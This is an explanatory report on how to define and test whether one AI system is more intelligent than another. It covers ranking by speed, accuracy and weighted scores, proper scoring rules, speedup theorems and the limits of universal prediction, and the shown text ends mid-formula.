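# How to define and test whether one AI system is more intelligent than another

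## What is compared, and what kinds of ranking there are

Buyers, regulators and researchers often say that one artificial intelligence (AI) system is more intelligent than another, but "more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found no standard definition, but they saw enough similarities to propose their own: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned this definition into a numerical measure.

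Researchers can make progress without first settling what intelligence is if they define the relation "more intelligent than" so exactly that two people with the same evidence must reach the same verdict. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes the standard for such a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that an exact replacement for an everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but that it makes little sense to ask whether it is right. The replacement should stay fairly close to ordinary use, be exact and simple, and help further research.

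There are three obvious ways to rank one AI system above another: it gives the same answers in less time, it is more accurate on every question, or it has a better weighted total score. These are standard constructions from mathematics and statistics rather than one author's theory of intelligence. The first two leave many pairs of systems unranked. The total score ranks every pair, but someone has to decide how much each question counts.

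### Five things to fix first

Nobody can judge whether the claim "this system is more intelligent than that one" is true until the speaker specifies the systems, the questions, the information each system has, the scoring method, and the hardware.

One product name can cover several systems, since the same model may run with or without a web search tool, and with more or less computation per question, and its answers may differ accordingly. In this report, a *system* is a fixed program with fixed hardware, tools and settings that takes a question and returns a *prediction*, meaning a probability for each possible answer. Changing a setting therefore makes a new system. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Pei Wang, an AI researcher who develops a reasoning system called NARS, distinguishes three kinds of comparison: between variants of one program, between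 different AI systems, and between computers, humans and animals. Wang explains that these comparisons have different purposes and give different results.

Treating a system as a source of predictions is a choice. Chen reviews six definitions of intelligence and finds the one based on predictive ability simple and comparatively easy to test, since checking a prediction is more straightforward than checking whether an agent has adapted to its environment. But this definition ignores action, so two people who both foresee rain count as equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. It also counts a weather-forecasting program as intelligent. Critics whom Chen cites add that it leaves out creativity, learning and the speed of inference. Speed is easy to add by timing the predictions, and some older definitions already included it. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Ray Kurzweil's definition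 refers to the optimal use of limited resources, "including time", and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's refers to the power to find an adequate solution "rapidly". Action is harder to add, so comparing predictions gives little information about what a system would do with them.

The choice of questions divides researchers more deeply. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes three attitudes to the claim that X is more intelligent than Y. Realists, who take intelligence to be a single capacity, accept the claim. Pluralists, who see many capacities with no common measure, reject it as a category error. Researchers between these positions accept only the qualified claim that X is more intelligent than Y at task T. Stating the set of questions puts the claim in this qualified form. A pluralist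 may still object that two systems never face the same problem. In the paper's example, a desert ant on its way home is not solving a "path planning" problem, because that problem exists only for the human who describes the ant. This objection is strong for ants but much weaker for two programs that read the same text and are marked against the same answer key. It regains its strength when someone generalises from those questions to intelligence at large.

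Two systems can also face the same questions with different information, since one may have a search engine or may have seen the questions in training. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that if two systems reach the same skill with the same amount of experience, the one that started with less prior knowledge is more intelligent. By that standard, a score on fixed questions does not compare intelligence. Wang, too, would call it a measure of skill and reserve "intelligence" for the ability to learn. To compare predictions, an evaluator need only state what information each system has, and either equalise it or accept that the result describes the program and its information together.

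Hardware matters because it affects *run time*, the time a system takes to return its prediction on stated hardware. A faster machine can cut a program's run time without changing any of its answers, so if a claim that one system is faster than another doesn't specify the hardware, the difference in speed may come from the machines rather than the programs.

### Partial orders, total orders and ties

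Suppose three pupils take exams in mathematics and history. Ann scores 70 and 60, Ben 60 and 50, and Cem 55 and 80. Ann beats Ben in both subjects, so she ranks above him however much each subject counts. Ann and Cem are *incomparable* because each beats the other in one subject. Adding the marks ranks all three pupils, with Cem at 135, Ann at 130 and Ben at 110, but only because the sum treats a mark in history as worth the same as a mark in mathematics.

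Comparison subject by subject gives a *partial order*. In mathematics, a relation "at least as good as" is a partial order if it meets three conditions:

1. Everything is at least as good as itself.
2. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
3. If x and y are each at least as good as the other, then x and y are the same thing.

A *total order* also requires that, of any two things, at least one is at least as good as the other. Ordinary numbers are a familiar example.

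For AI systems, the relation "at least as accurate as" fails condition 3, because two different programs can return identical predictions, and each is then at least as accurate as the other. Strictly, the relation is a *preorder*, which has to meet only conditions 1 and 2. Counting systems with identical results as tied, and ranking the groups of tied systems instead, satisfies all three conditions. The usual terms can then be applied to systems as well. A partial order of systems is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs incomparable, and a total order is a consistent ranking that places every pair, with ties allowed.

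Being incomparable is different from being about equal. If x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z. Incomparability does not carry over in this way. Cem is incomparable with both Ann and Ben, yet Ann is ahead of Ben. The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a total order that keeps all its existing rankings. Ties aside, the three pupils have three such extensions. Ann is ahead of Ben in all of them, and Cem comes first in one, second in another and last in the third. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one extension over the others.

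Rankings of this kind do not need a unit. Wang argues that comparison is more fundamental than measurement. If people can properly measure a property, they can compare any two things that have it, but they may be able to compare things without being able to measure them. This can happen because the relation leaves some pairs unranked or because the property has no natural unit. For example, people can rank minerals by which scratches which without saying how many units harder one is than another. Wang expects even the versions of NARS to form only a partial order, since their performance may still depend on environments and tasks. If a system is more intelligent than p percent of the systems compared with it so far, p can serve as its "IQ", but this number depends on which systems have been compared.

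Such a rank can be misleading when the order is partial. When the pupils are compared subject by subject, Ann beats one of her two rivals, so she gets 50. Ben and Cem beat nobody, so both get 0, even though Ben lost to Ann and Cem didn't lose to anyone.

The formal literature on intelligence also includes partial orders. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains one, a variant of an order relation that ranks AI systems by expected reward. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, derives another from how uniformly agents succeed over increasingly complex ranges of sensory input.

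### Scoring a prediction

The pupils already had marks, but a system gives probabilities, which someone has to turn into marks. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the true answer, and a *scoring rule* is the formula that produces it. In this report, a lower loss is better. Most recent work follows the same convention, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, though some influential older papers reverse the sign.

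Let p be the probability that a system assigned to the true answer. *Squared loss* is (1 − p)², and *log loss* is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both are zero when p is 1. At p = 0.9 they are 0.01 and 0.105, and at p = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.693. They differ most when p is near zero. At p = 0.01 squared loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while log loss is 4.61 and has no maximum. If a system gives the true answer a probability of exactly 0, its log loss is infinite, and its average log loss stays infinite however well it does on later questions.

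Squared loss comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", or announcing something other than what they believed. His formula adds the squared errors over all possible answers, so the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. For a question with two answers, it equals 2(1 − p)². In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, whereas forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

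The property Brier was after now has a name. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this definition. For squared loss on a yes-or-no question the check takes one line. Someone who believes that the answer is yes with probability q, and reports r, has an expected loss of

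q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when r equals q. Compare the rule 1 − p, which looks just as natural. Under it a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.42, and one who believes 0.7 and reports certainty expects to lose only 0.30. Exaggeration pays. Log loss is strictly proper, like squared loss. With three or more possible answers the short form (1 − p)² no longer has the property, and Brier's full sum has to take its place.

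Propriety is a guarantee about average loss, so the sounder estimate can still lose on a single question. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1 has a lower loss than one who gave it 0.7, even if 0.7 was the sounder estimate. There is also more than one proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so anyone comparing forecasters must choose a rule to suit the application. Suppose a cautious system gives the truth a probability of 0.5 on each of four yes-or-no questions, while a bold one gives it 0.95 on three and 0.05 on the fourth. The bold system has the lower total squared loss (0.91 against 1.00) but the higher total log loss (3.15 against 2.77), because of its one confident mistake. The two rules can disagree about totals in this way, but they always agree about which system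 did better on a single yes-or-no question, since both losses fall as the probability given to the truth rises.

### Four systems and four questions

This example compares four invented systems, A, B, C and D, on four yes-or-no questions with known answers. All the systems have the same information and run on the same type of machine. Each cell gives the probability the system assigns to the true answer, then its run time in seconds.

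| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (10 s) | 0.7 (10 s) | 0.6 (20 s) | 0.7 (20 s) |
| B | 0.6 (5 s) | 0.7 (5 s) | 0.6 (10 s) | 0.7 (10 s) |
| C | 0.8 (30 s) | 0.9 (30 s) | 0.7 (60 s) | 0.8 (60 s) |
| D | 0.9 (30 s) | 0.9 (30 s) | 0.5 (60 s) | 0.8 (60 s) |

With only two possible answers, the probability on the true one fixes the whole prediction. The squared losses follow directly.

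| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Under the speed definition, one system is more intelligent than another if both make the same prediction on every question and the first is never slower and is faster on at least one question. B ranks above A because it makes the same predictions in half the time. The definition ranks no other pair. C and D have equal run times on every question, but the definition does not apply to them because their predictions differ on questions 1 and 3.

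By the definition from accuracy, one system is more intelligent than another if its loss is no higher on any question and lower on at least one. This relation is called *dominance*. C dominates both A and B, even though it takes six times as long as B, because the definition doesn't include run time. A and B tie. D is incomparable with the others because it is the most accurate of the four on question 1 and the least accurate on question 3.

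The total-score definition gives each question an *importance weight*, the share of the total that the question contributes, and these weights add up to 1. A system's total is the sum of its losses, each multiplied by the question's weight, and the system with the lower total is the more intelligent. If each question has a weight of one quarter, C has a total of 0.045 and D has 0.0775, so this definition ranks C above D, a pair that neither speed nor accuracy could rank. A and B follow, tied at 0.125.

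Weighting the questions equally is itself a choice, and a critic can ask what justifies it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the assumption that all intelligent beings can be placed on one line from less to more intelligent. They imagine someone sorting cognitive tasks into types, weighting the types, measuring a system on each and combining the results. One such model might give the system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another model, about as plausible, that gave a very different score. Their argument holds for the invented systems C and D, because D comes out ahead if question 1 gets 85 percent of the weight and the other questions get 5 percent each. It does not apply to C and A, because C has the lower loss on every question and would therefore beat A under any choice of weights. Even for C and D, the statement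 "C is better when the four questions count equally" is definite and true, and someone who cares mostly about question 1 can accept it and still choose D.

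## Testing for greater speed

Under the speed definition, one system ranks above another only if it gives the same predictions, is never slower and is sometimes faster. B therefore ranks above A. C cannot be ranked against either because its predictions differ from theirs, so its long run times and better answers have no effect.

The definition ranks two systems only if they make identical predictions, and even then it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a fifth system, E, makes the same predictions as A and B but takes 2 seconds on each of the first two questions and 15 seconds on each of the others. E ranks above A, but E and B are incomparable because each is quicker than the other on two questions.

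### Why the answers have to match

If the predictions did not have to match, a program that instantly answered "yes" to every question would rank above every system that worked out its answers. Wilks (2019) points out in *Danger Ahead With AI* that speed alone cannot make a machine superintelligent, since very fast calculators have existed for decades. Requiring only that the faster system's answers be at least as good would also exclude the "yes" program, but this needs a scoring rule and so mixes speed with accuracy.

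Requiring exactly equal answers is strict when the answers are probabilities, because even two copies of one neural network can differ in the sixth decimal place if their chips round differently. An evaluator could round every prediction to two decimals before comparing, although 0.604 and 0.606 would then count as different answers. Unlike rounding, treating predictions within 0.01 of each other as equal could let X rank above Y and Y above Z without X ranking above Z, because 0.600 would match 0.608 and 0.608 would match 0.616, but 0.600 would not match 0.616.

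Requiring two systems to give the same answers does not exclude a lookup table. Anyone who has seen A's four predictions can store them in a program that returns them in a hundredth of a second. That program ranks above B on these four questions, even though it cannot answer a fifth. The evaluator can guard against this by asking questions that the builder has not seen, or by requiring the same answers over a class of questions too large to store.

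### Which time counts

Users notice how many seconds they wait, but an evaluator could instead count the steps a program performs or measure the energy it uses. Suppose B gets its speed by spreading A's calculation over four processor cores, while A uses one. B finishes sooner, but if coordinating the cores takes extra steps, A performs fewer steps. If the machine draws 100 watts with one core busy and 250 with four, A also uses less energy on all four questions. On question 1, for example, A uses 1,000 joules and B uses 1,250.

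Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources computations need, treats time and memory under one general definition. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), show that for any two measures that meet this definition, a computable function of either one gives an upper limit on the other. They add that the function may be arbitrarily large, so the result does not mean much in practice. It does not guarantee that A and B rank in the same order on time as on memory.

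Hardware can also reverse the result. On a machine three times as fast, A answers question 1 in 3.3 seconds, which is faster than B on the old machine. A customer who will use each system on its supplier's own hardware needs this comparison. Someone who wants to know which program is better has to run both on the same machine, and the result still depends on which machine they choose. On a single core, B gains nothing from splitting the work but still has to do the extra steps, so A is faster.

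Theorists usually require a program to be faster on all but finitely many inputs, so storing a few answers gives no advantage. Every program meets this condition on a test of four questions, since all four can be exceptions. With infinitely many questions, the condition can be too lenient. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) reports the objection that a program that becomes faster only for inputs beyond 10^1000 is worthless for practical computing.

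Theorists also tend to ignore constant factors, because Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do the same work in a fraction of the steps if their designer packs several symbols into one. If a factor of two doesn't count, A and B tie. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows how misleading this can be, using the multiplication of two n × n matrices as an example. The standard method takes fewer than 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes at most c·n^2.81, where c is a constant. The cleverer method must be faster for large enough n, but if c were 20, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 180,000 rows. Hutter wrote that nobody used it in practice, because the real c was so large that the standard method was faster at every size that came up.

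### Problems with no fastest program

Among all the programs that give the same answers, one might expect some program to be the fastest. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some problems there is none. Whatever program someone writes for such a problem, another program gives the same answers and is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. "Much faster" can be as demanding as one likes. For any computable function r there is a problem such that every program i that solves it has a rival j that also solves it, with

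time_i(n) ≥ r(time_j(n)) for all sufficiently large n.

If r(n) = 2ⁿ, then on a large enough input where one program takes 2^1000 steps, a second program takes at most 1,000, and a third takes at most 10. This can hold even for a problem that consists entirely of yes-or-no questions.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft's proof first establishes the result for memory, which a program can reuse, and then extends it to time. They number all programs and define the problem by choosing its correct answer for one input at a time. At input n, they look for the lowest-numbered program i, not yet crossed off, that finishes within a memory limit of h(n − i). They set the correct answer to one more than that program's answer, which makes the program wrong, and cross it off. A program that solves the problem is never wrong, so it must use at least its limit on almost every input. A longer program can store a table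 of what happened to the first k programs, so it has to simulate only the later ones, for which the smaller limit h(n − k) is enough. Since k can be arbitrarily large and h grows very fast, for every program that solves the problem there is another that solves it with far less memory.

For such a problem, no program is at least as fast as all the others, so the speed ordering has no top. Blum showed that when the speed-up is large, no program can take each solution of the problem and return a faster one. As van Emde Boas explains, this is because nobody can calculate in advance how long the table has to be. If the faster program may give finitely many wrong answers, a program can find it under fairly general conditions. The search is therefore impossible partly because the faster program must give the same answers.

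Hartmanis and Hopcroft apply the theorem to two computers, one that performs an enormous number of operations per second and another that performs one every hundred years. For some problems, whatever program the fast computer runs, another program finishes sooner on the slow computer if the input is large enough.

An evaluator can still rank a shortlist of systems, because Blum's theorem is about all possible programs, and any finite set of systems contains at least one that has no faster equivalent in the set. The problems in the proof are also artificial, and van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that any of them would prove to be an interesting mathematical theory.

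### A program that is almost the fastest

Hutter's paper contains what looks like the opposite result. For any program p*, he constructs a program M that gives the same answers and is, on large inputs, at most about five times slower than the fastest rival that meets certain conditions. If p is a program that provably gives the same answers as p*, and t_p(x) is a proven upper limit on its run time on input x, then

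time_M(x) ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

M searches for a fast program, which nobody has to know in advance, by dividing its computing time among three processes. The first uses 10 percent of the time to go through all possible proofs in order of length, and lists every program proven equivalent to p*, along with its proven time limit. The second, also with 10 percent, calculates these limits for the current input and notes which program has the lowest. The third uses the remaining 80 percent to run the best program found so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, restarting each time and switching whenever a better program turns up.

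If the shortest proof for p takes 1,000 bits to write down, the overhead c_p is above 10^300 steps. Hutter concedes that this somewhat spoils the practical use of M. M applied to A would reproduce A's predictions, including its mistakes. If B is provably equivalent to A, M would take at most about five times as long as B on sufficiently long questions. On questions that A answers in ten seconds, the overhead would make M far too slow to be useful.

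Hutter's result is consistent with Blum's because it compares M only with programs that have a proof of correctness. Take a problem with Blum's speed-up for r(n) = 2ⁿ, and let M be Hutter's program for it. By Blum's theorem, some program j solves the problem so quickly that M's time is at least 2 to the power of j's time on all large inputs. If j had a proof of correctness in the proof system that M searches, M would need at most a fixed multiple of j's time plus a fixed number of steps. These two bounds contradict each other, since 2ᵗ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of t. So j has no such proof, and Hutter's guarantee does not cover it. M has no such proof either, as van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

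### Clock rates and neurons

People often compare the speed of AI systems and humans by comparing their parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists components "ten million times faster than neurons" among the advantages of digital minds. A graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that this difference does not mean AI thinks millions of times faster than humans.

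The essay calculates how long a chip takes to do useful work, since no useful piece of work fits into one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical language model performs about 200 of these in sequence for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. The A100 dates from 2020 and newer hardware gives different figures, but a chip's clock rate still doesn't show how many ticks an answer takes.

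An AI chip engineer replied that hardware with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the A100's successor. The essay's author called the idea speculative because each layer of the network has to wait for the one before it and signals cannot travel faster than light. Even if such hardware were built, a model running on it would be a different system from the one people use today.

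Another reader objected that what matters is how fast a machine solves a problem, and that AI has been far faster than humans at every task it has mastered. The author answered that the gap varies enormously. A model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 times faster than a quick typist, whereas computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people. The reader was right to time how long a machine takes to solve a problem, but the speed definition also requires the systems to give the same answers. A calculator and a careful person get the same products, so the faster calculator ranks higher at multiplication. But a model and a person would write different essays, so the definition does not rank them at essay writing, however long each takes.

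The essay recommends comparing total output instead, such as operations per second. This is a sensible measure of capacity, but it doesn't measure run time. Four copies of A on four machines finish the four example questions in 20 seconds, while B, on one machine, takes 30 seconds to answer them in turn, even though B is faster than A on every question.

### Faster copies and better answers

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed from quality. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, summarises the other kind as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5* compares the two to ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster or by baking a better one. If baker B makes baker A's cake in half the time and baker C makes a better cake,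 the speed definition counts only B's improvement.

Greater speed does not turn A into C. If A ran a thousand times faster, it would still give the true answer to question 1 a probability of 0.6. It could use the time it saves to check its work and revise its predictions only if its program included those steps, and adding them would make it a different system. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work through the steps of any program by hand, but this does not show that quality is only a matter of speed. Someone who works through C's program by hand is a very slow copy of C, because their own judgement plays no part in the answers.

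## Testing for greater accuracy on every question

Under the accuracy definition, one system ranks above another if it is at least as accurate on every question and more accurate on at least one. C therefore ranks above A and B, but D ranks neither above nor below any of them because it answers question 3 poorly.

If the evaluator dropped question 3, D would rank above the other three systems. Adding a question can make a ranked pair incomparable, but never the reverse, because each system in an incomparable pair has already beaten the other on at least one question. Long tests therefore tend to rank few pairs. Suppose one system has a 90 percent chance of coming closer to the truth than another on each question. Its chance of winning every question is about 66 percent on a four-question test, but about 1 in 38,000 on a hundred-question test.

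Some of those defeats are due to bad luck rather than bad judgement. If it rains on seven days out of ten, a forecaster who says 70 percent every day has a better estimate than one who says 60 percent, but has a higher loss on the three dry days, so neither ranks above the other. An evaluator can treat the ten days as one question and compare the average squared losses, which are 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.22 for the second. But a low loss on one day can offset a high loss on another, so the average doesn't test whether one forecaster did at least as well every day.

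### When the scoring rule matters

On a yes-or-no question, the system that gave the true answer a higher probability has both the lower squared loss and the lower log loss. The same is true of any other loss that falls as the probability p on the true answer rises, even 1 − p. The evaluator can therefore compare the probabilities directly, without calculating a loss.

With three or more possible answers, the scoring rules can rank two systems differently on a single question. Suppose one system assigns the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, another assigns them 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, and the first answer is true. Log loss depends only on the probability of the true answer, so it favours the first system (0.69 against 0.73). Brier's sum favours the second (0.41 against 0.50), because it also penalises the first system for putting so much probability on one wrong answer.

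The verdict can also depend on how an evaluator divides the questions. Total log loss is the same whether two questions are asked together or separately, which *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates with the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground. But the accuracy ordering can change, even with log loss. Suppose an evaluator merges questions 1 and 3 into one question with four possible answers, one for each combination. If each system treats the two as independent, C gives the true combination a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and D gives it 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. C and D tie on the other two questions, so C now ranks above D. An evaluator who wants a fair result should fix the list of questions, including how finely to divide them, before seeing any predictions.

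### Errors that nobody can foresee

One can test whether another system could have predicted a system's mistakes, instead of whether the system wins on every question. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines an agent as *epistemically efficient* relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not be able to predict that it will guess 10 percent too high. If you had a good reason to expect this, the superintelligence could use the same reason to correct its estimate. The closest familiar case is the short-term price of a heavily traded share, which is often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

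An efficient system may be less accurate than another system on individual questions. D's 0.5 on question 3 stops it from ranking above A, but it does not show that A could have foreseen the error. Testing whether A can foresee D's errors takes many questions, and A has to commit to its corrections before anyone knows the answers. Suppose D gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on a hundred questions, and A announces in advance that 0.9 would be closer. If the answer is yes on ninety of them, A's correction lowers the average squared loss from 0.10 to 0.09. This is evidence that D is not efficient relative to A, and the evidence is stronger if A can do it again.

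Efficiency alone does not put one system above another, since two forecasters who both say 50 percent for every toss of a fair coin are efficient relative to each other. It is still a demanding standard, because one predictable bias anywhere in the domain breaks it. A commenter on Arbital objected that it roughly means "smarter in every way", whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that neither the safety problem nor economic value changes much at that threshold. Someone conceded in reply that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defended the concept as a short answer to people who claim that a very capable AI will believe something that a human can see is wrong. That defence works for a system far ahead of its critics, but systems as close as C and D may well each be able to foresee some of the other's errors.

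### One world or all possible worlds

C ranks above A because of which answers happened to be true. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that minds with the same starting information will tend to make the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check predictions against. This makes accuracy in the actual world fairly objective once someone has chosen the questions. A much stronger claim would be that C is more accurate than A whatever the world is like.

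No such claim can be true of C and A. On question 1, C gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and A gives it 0.6. In a possible world where the opposite answer is true, C gives the truth 0.2 and A gives it 0.4, so A does better. The same reversal occurs for any two systems that differ on any yes-or-no question. If every combination of answers counts as a possible world, the accuracy ordering places no system above another, and only systems with identical predictions tie.

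Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a similar result for systems that act. A *policy* chooses each action based on what has happened so far, and an *environment* responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it, where dominance compares values across environments instead of losses across questions. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments.

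The proof supposes that some policy Y dominates a policy X and derives a contradiction:

1. Y does better than X in at least one environment. So after some shared history, at a step k, the two must choose different actions while there are still rewards to gain.
2. Now take an environment that reproduces this history up to step k. From then on, it pays a reward of 1 at every step if the policy chose X's action at step k, and 0 at every step if it chose anything else.
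3. In this environment X's total is higher than Y's by γ_k + γ_(k+1) + …, where γ_t is the weight of a reward at step t. So Y does worse than X somewhere and does not dominate it.

Leike and Hutter call such environments the "buddy environments" of X. Each one needs to store only a finite history and a single action, so a program can run it even if no program can run X. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI, his mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, is Pareto optimal. By Leike and Hutter's theorem, a policy that never does anything is also Pareto optimal, so this property doesn't set AIXI apart.

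Nobody expects to meet a buddy environment, which gives reward forever because of one arbitrary choice. But an evaluator can't exclude it by leaving out complicated environments, because it has only finitely many states. The evaluator needs another reason to exclude it or has to give it a low weight, and Leike and Hutter show that the standard way of setting such weights depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer.

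Leaving some problems out can be reasonable. *On the Measure of Intelligence* discusses the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem. Chollet points out that this average counts all problems equally, whereas the problems that matter in our universe are a special selection. C's lead over A also applies to such a selection, in this case the four questions and their actual answers.

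### No program predicts everything

Even if the accuracy ordering cannot rank systems across all possible worlds, one might hope for a program that eventually learns any pattern a computer can produce. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof that there is none. He considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A sequence is *computable* if some program can write it out. For any predictor p that always gives an answer, define a sequence by reversing each of its predictions:

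x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

A program can generate this sequence by running p and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is computable and p is wrong at every step.

One simple predictor guesses whichever symbol, 0 or 1, has been more common so far, and guesses 1 if there is a tie. Suppose each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 1, so the first symbol is 0. Now 0 is more common, so it guesses 0 and the second symbol is 1. That makes a tie, so it guesses 1 and the third symbol is 0. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A child would soon spot this pattern, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

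The same problem arises when predictors give probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of inductive reasoning. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. The predictor's log loss is then at least 0.693 at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. A program written to produce that sequence predicts it with no loss. Every computable predictor is therefore far less accurate than some other computable predictor on some sequence, so none is the most accurate on every sequence.

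Sterkenburg also describes how to come close to one. A *mixture* combines the predictions of several predictors, and gives more weight over time to those that have done well. If predictor i starts with weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that i gives it. Taking logarithms,

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of i + ln(1/w),

however long the sequence is. A mixture that starts with equal weights on C and D can fall behind the better of them by at most ln 2, or 0.69. On the four example questions, taken in order, its total log loss is 1.01, between C's 0.91 and D's 1.13. It still does not rank above either of them, because it gives the truth a lower probability than D on question 1 and than C on question 3. A mixture of all computable predictors would stay within a fixed distance of every one of them, but Putnam's argument shows that no program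 can compute it. If one could, some sequence would make its loss grow without limit while another predictor lost nothing.

A more complex program can learn more patterns. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. He shows that some predictor about n bits long can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and that no predictor much shorter than that can. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 eventually gets everything right on a sequence that starts with a million random symbols and continues with only 0s, but it fails on the much simpler sequence of all 1s.

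These sequences can arise whenever an opponent can run a copy of the predictor. In a guessing game, the opponent only has to choose the option that the predictor considers less likely. Wolpert proves a related limit in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I*. No computer, even an infinitely fast one, can correctly predict the future of every physical system outside it before that future happens. He describes the proof as a physical version of the liar paradox, and it assumes that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first. The result implies that every system will fail on some question, but not necessarily one that an evaluator wants to ask.

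### Updates that gain and lose

A developer could use the accuracy ordering to test a program that rewrites itself, accepting a new version only if it ranked above the old one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, explains why this is difficult for general-purpose software. A program with one task improves if it does the task faster or with fewer errors, but a general-purpose program may improve in one area and get worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better. For example, if D were an update of C, it would do better on question 1 and worse on question 3.

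A developer who accepted only updates that rank higher would never make the program worse on any test question, but would reject D and, on a long test, almost every other update. Yampolskiy suggests approximating a program's intelligence with IQ tests suited to machines. This gives every version a score, but lets gains on some questions make up for losses on others. Wang sees less need to decide which version is more intelligent, because changes that help with some tasks and hurt with others may produce versions of his program NARS that have different "personalities", each adapted to different domains, but roughly the same level of intelligence.

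### Skill and the ability to learn

Wang and Chollet object more fundamentally that accuracy shows skill, while intelligence has to do with learning. Wang writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t and associates intelligence with S′(t), the rate at which that ability changes. He argues that skill is a rough guide to learning ability in humans because people start with similar innate abilities. Computer systems don't, and one with a high score may be unable to learn anything.

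Chollet argues that developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. His example is a table that stores past situations with the right response to each. In a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar past one. With unlimited data, such a table can reach any level of skill at a video game, although it hardly generalises. If C had practised on a million similar questions and A on a thousand, C's better predictions might show only that it had more practice.

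His own measure gives a system credit for each task in proportion to

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

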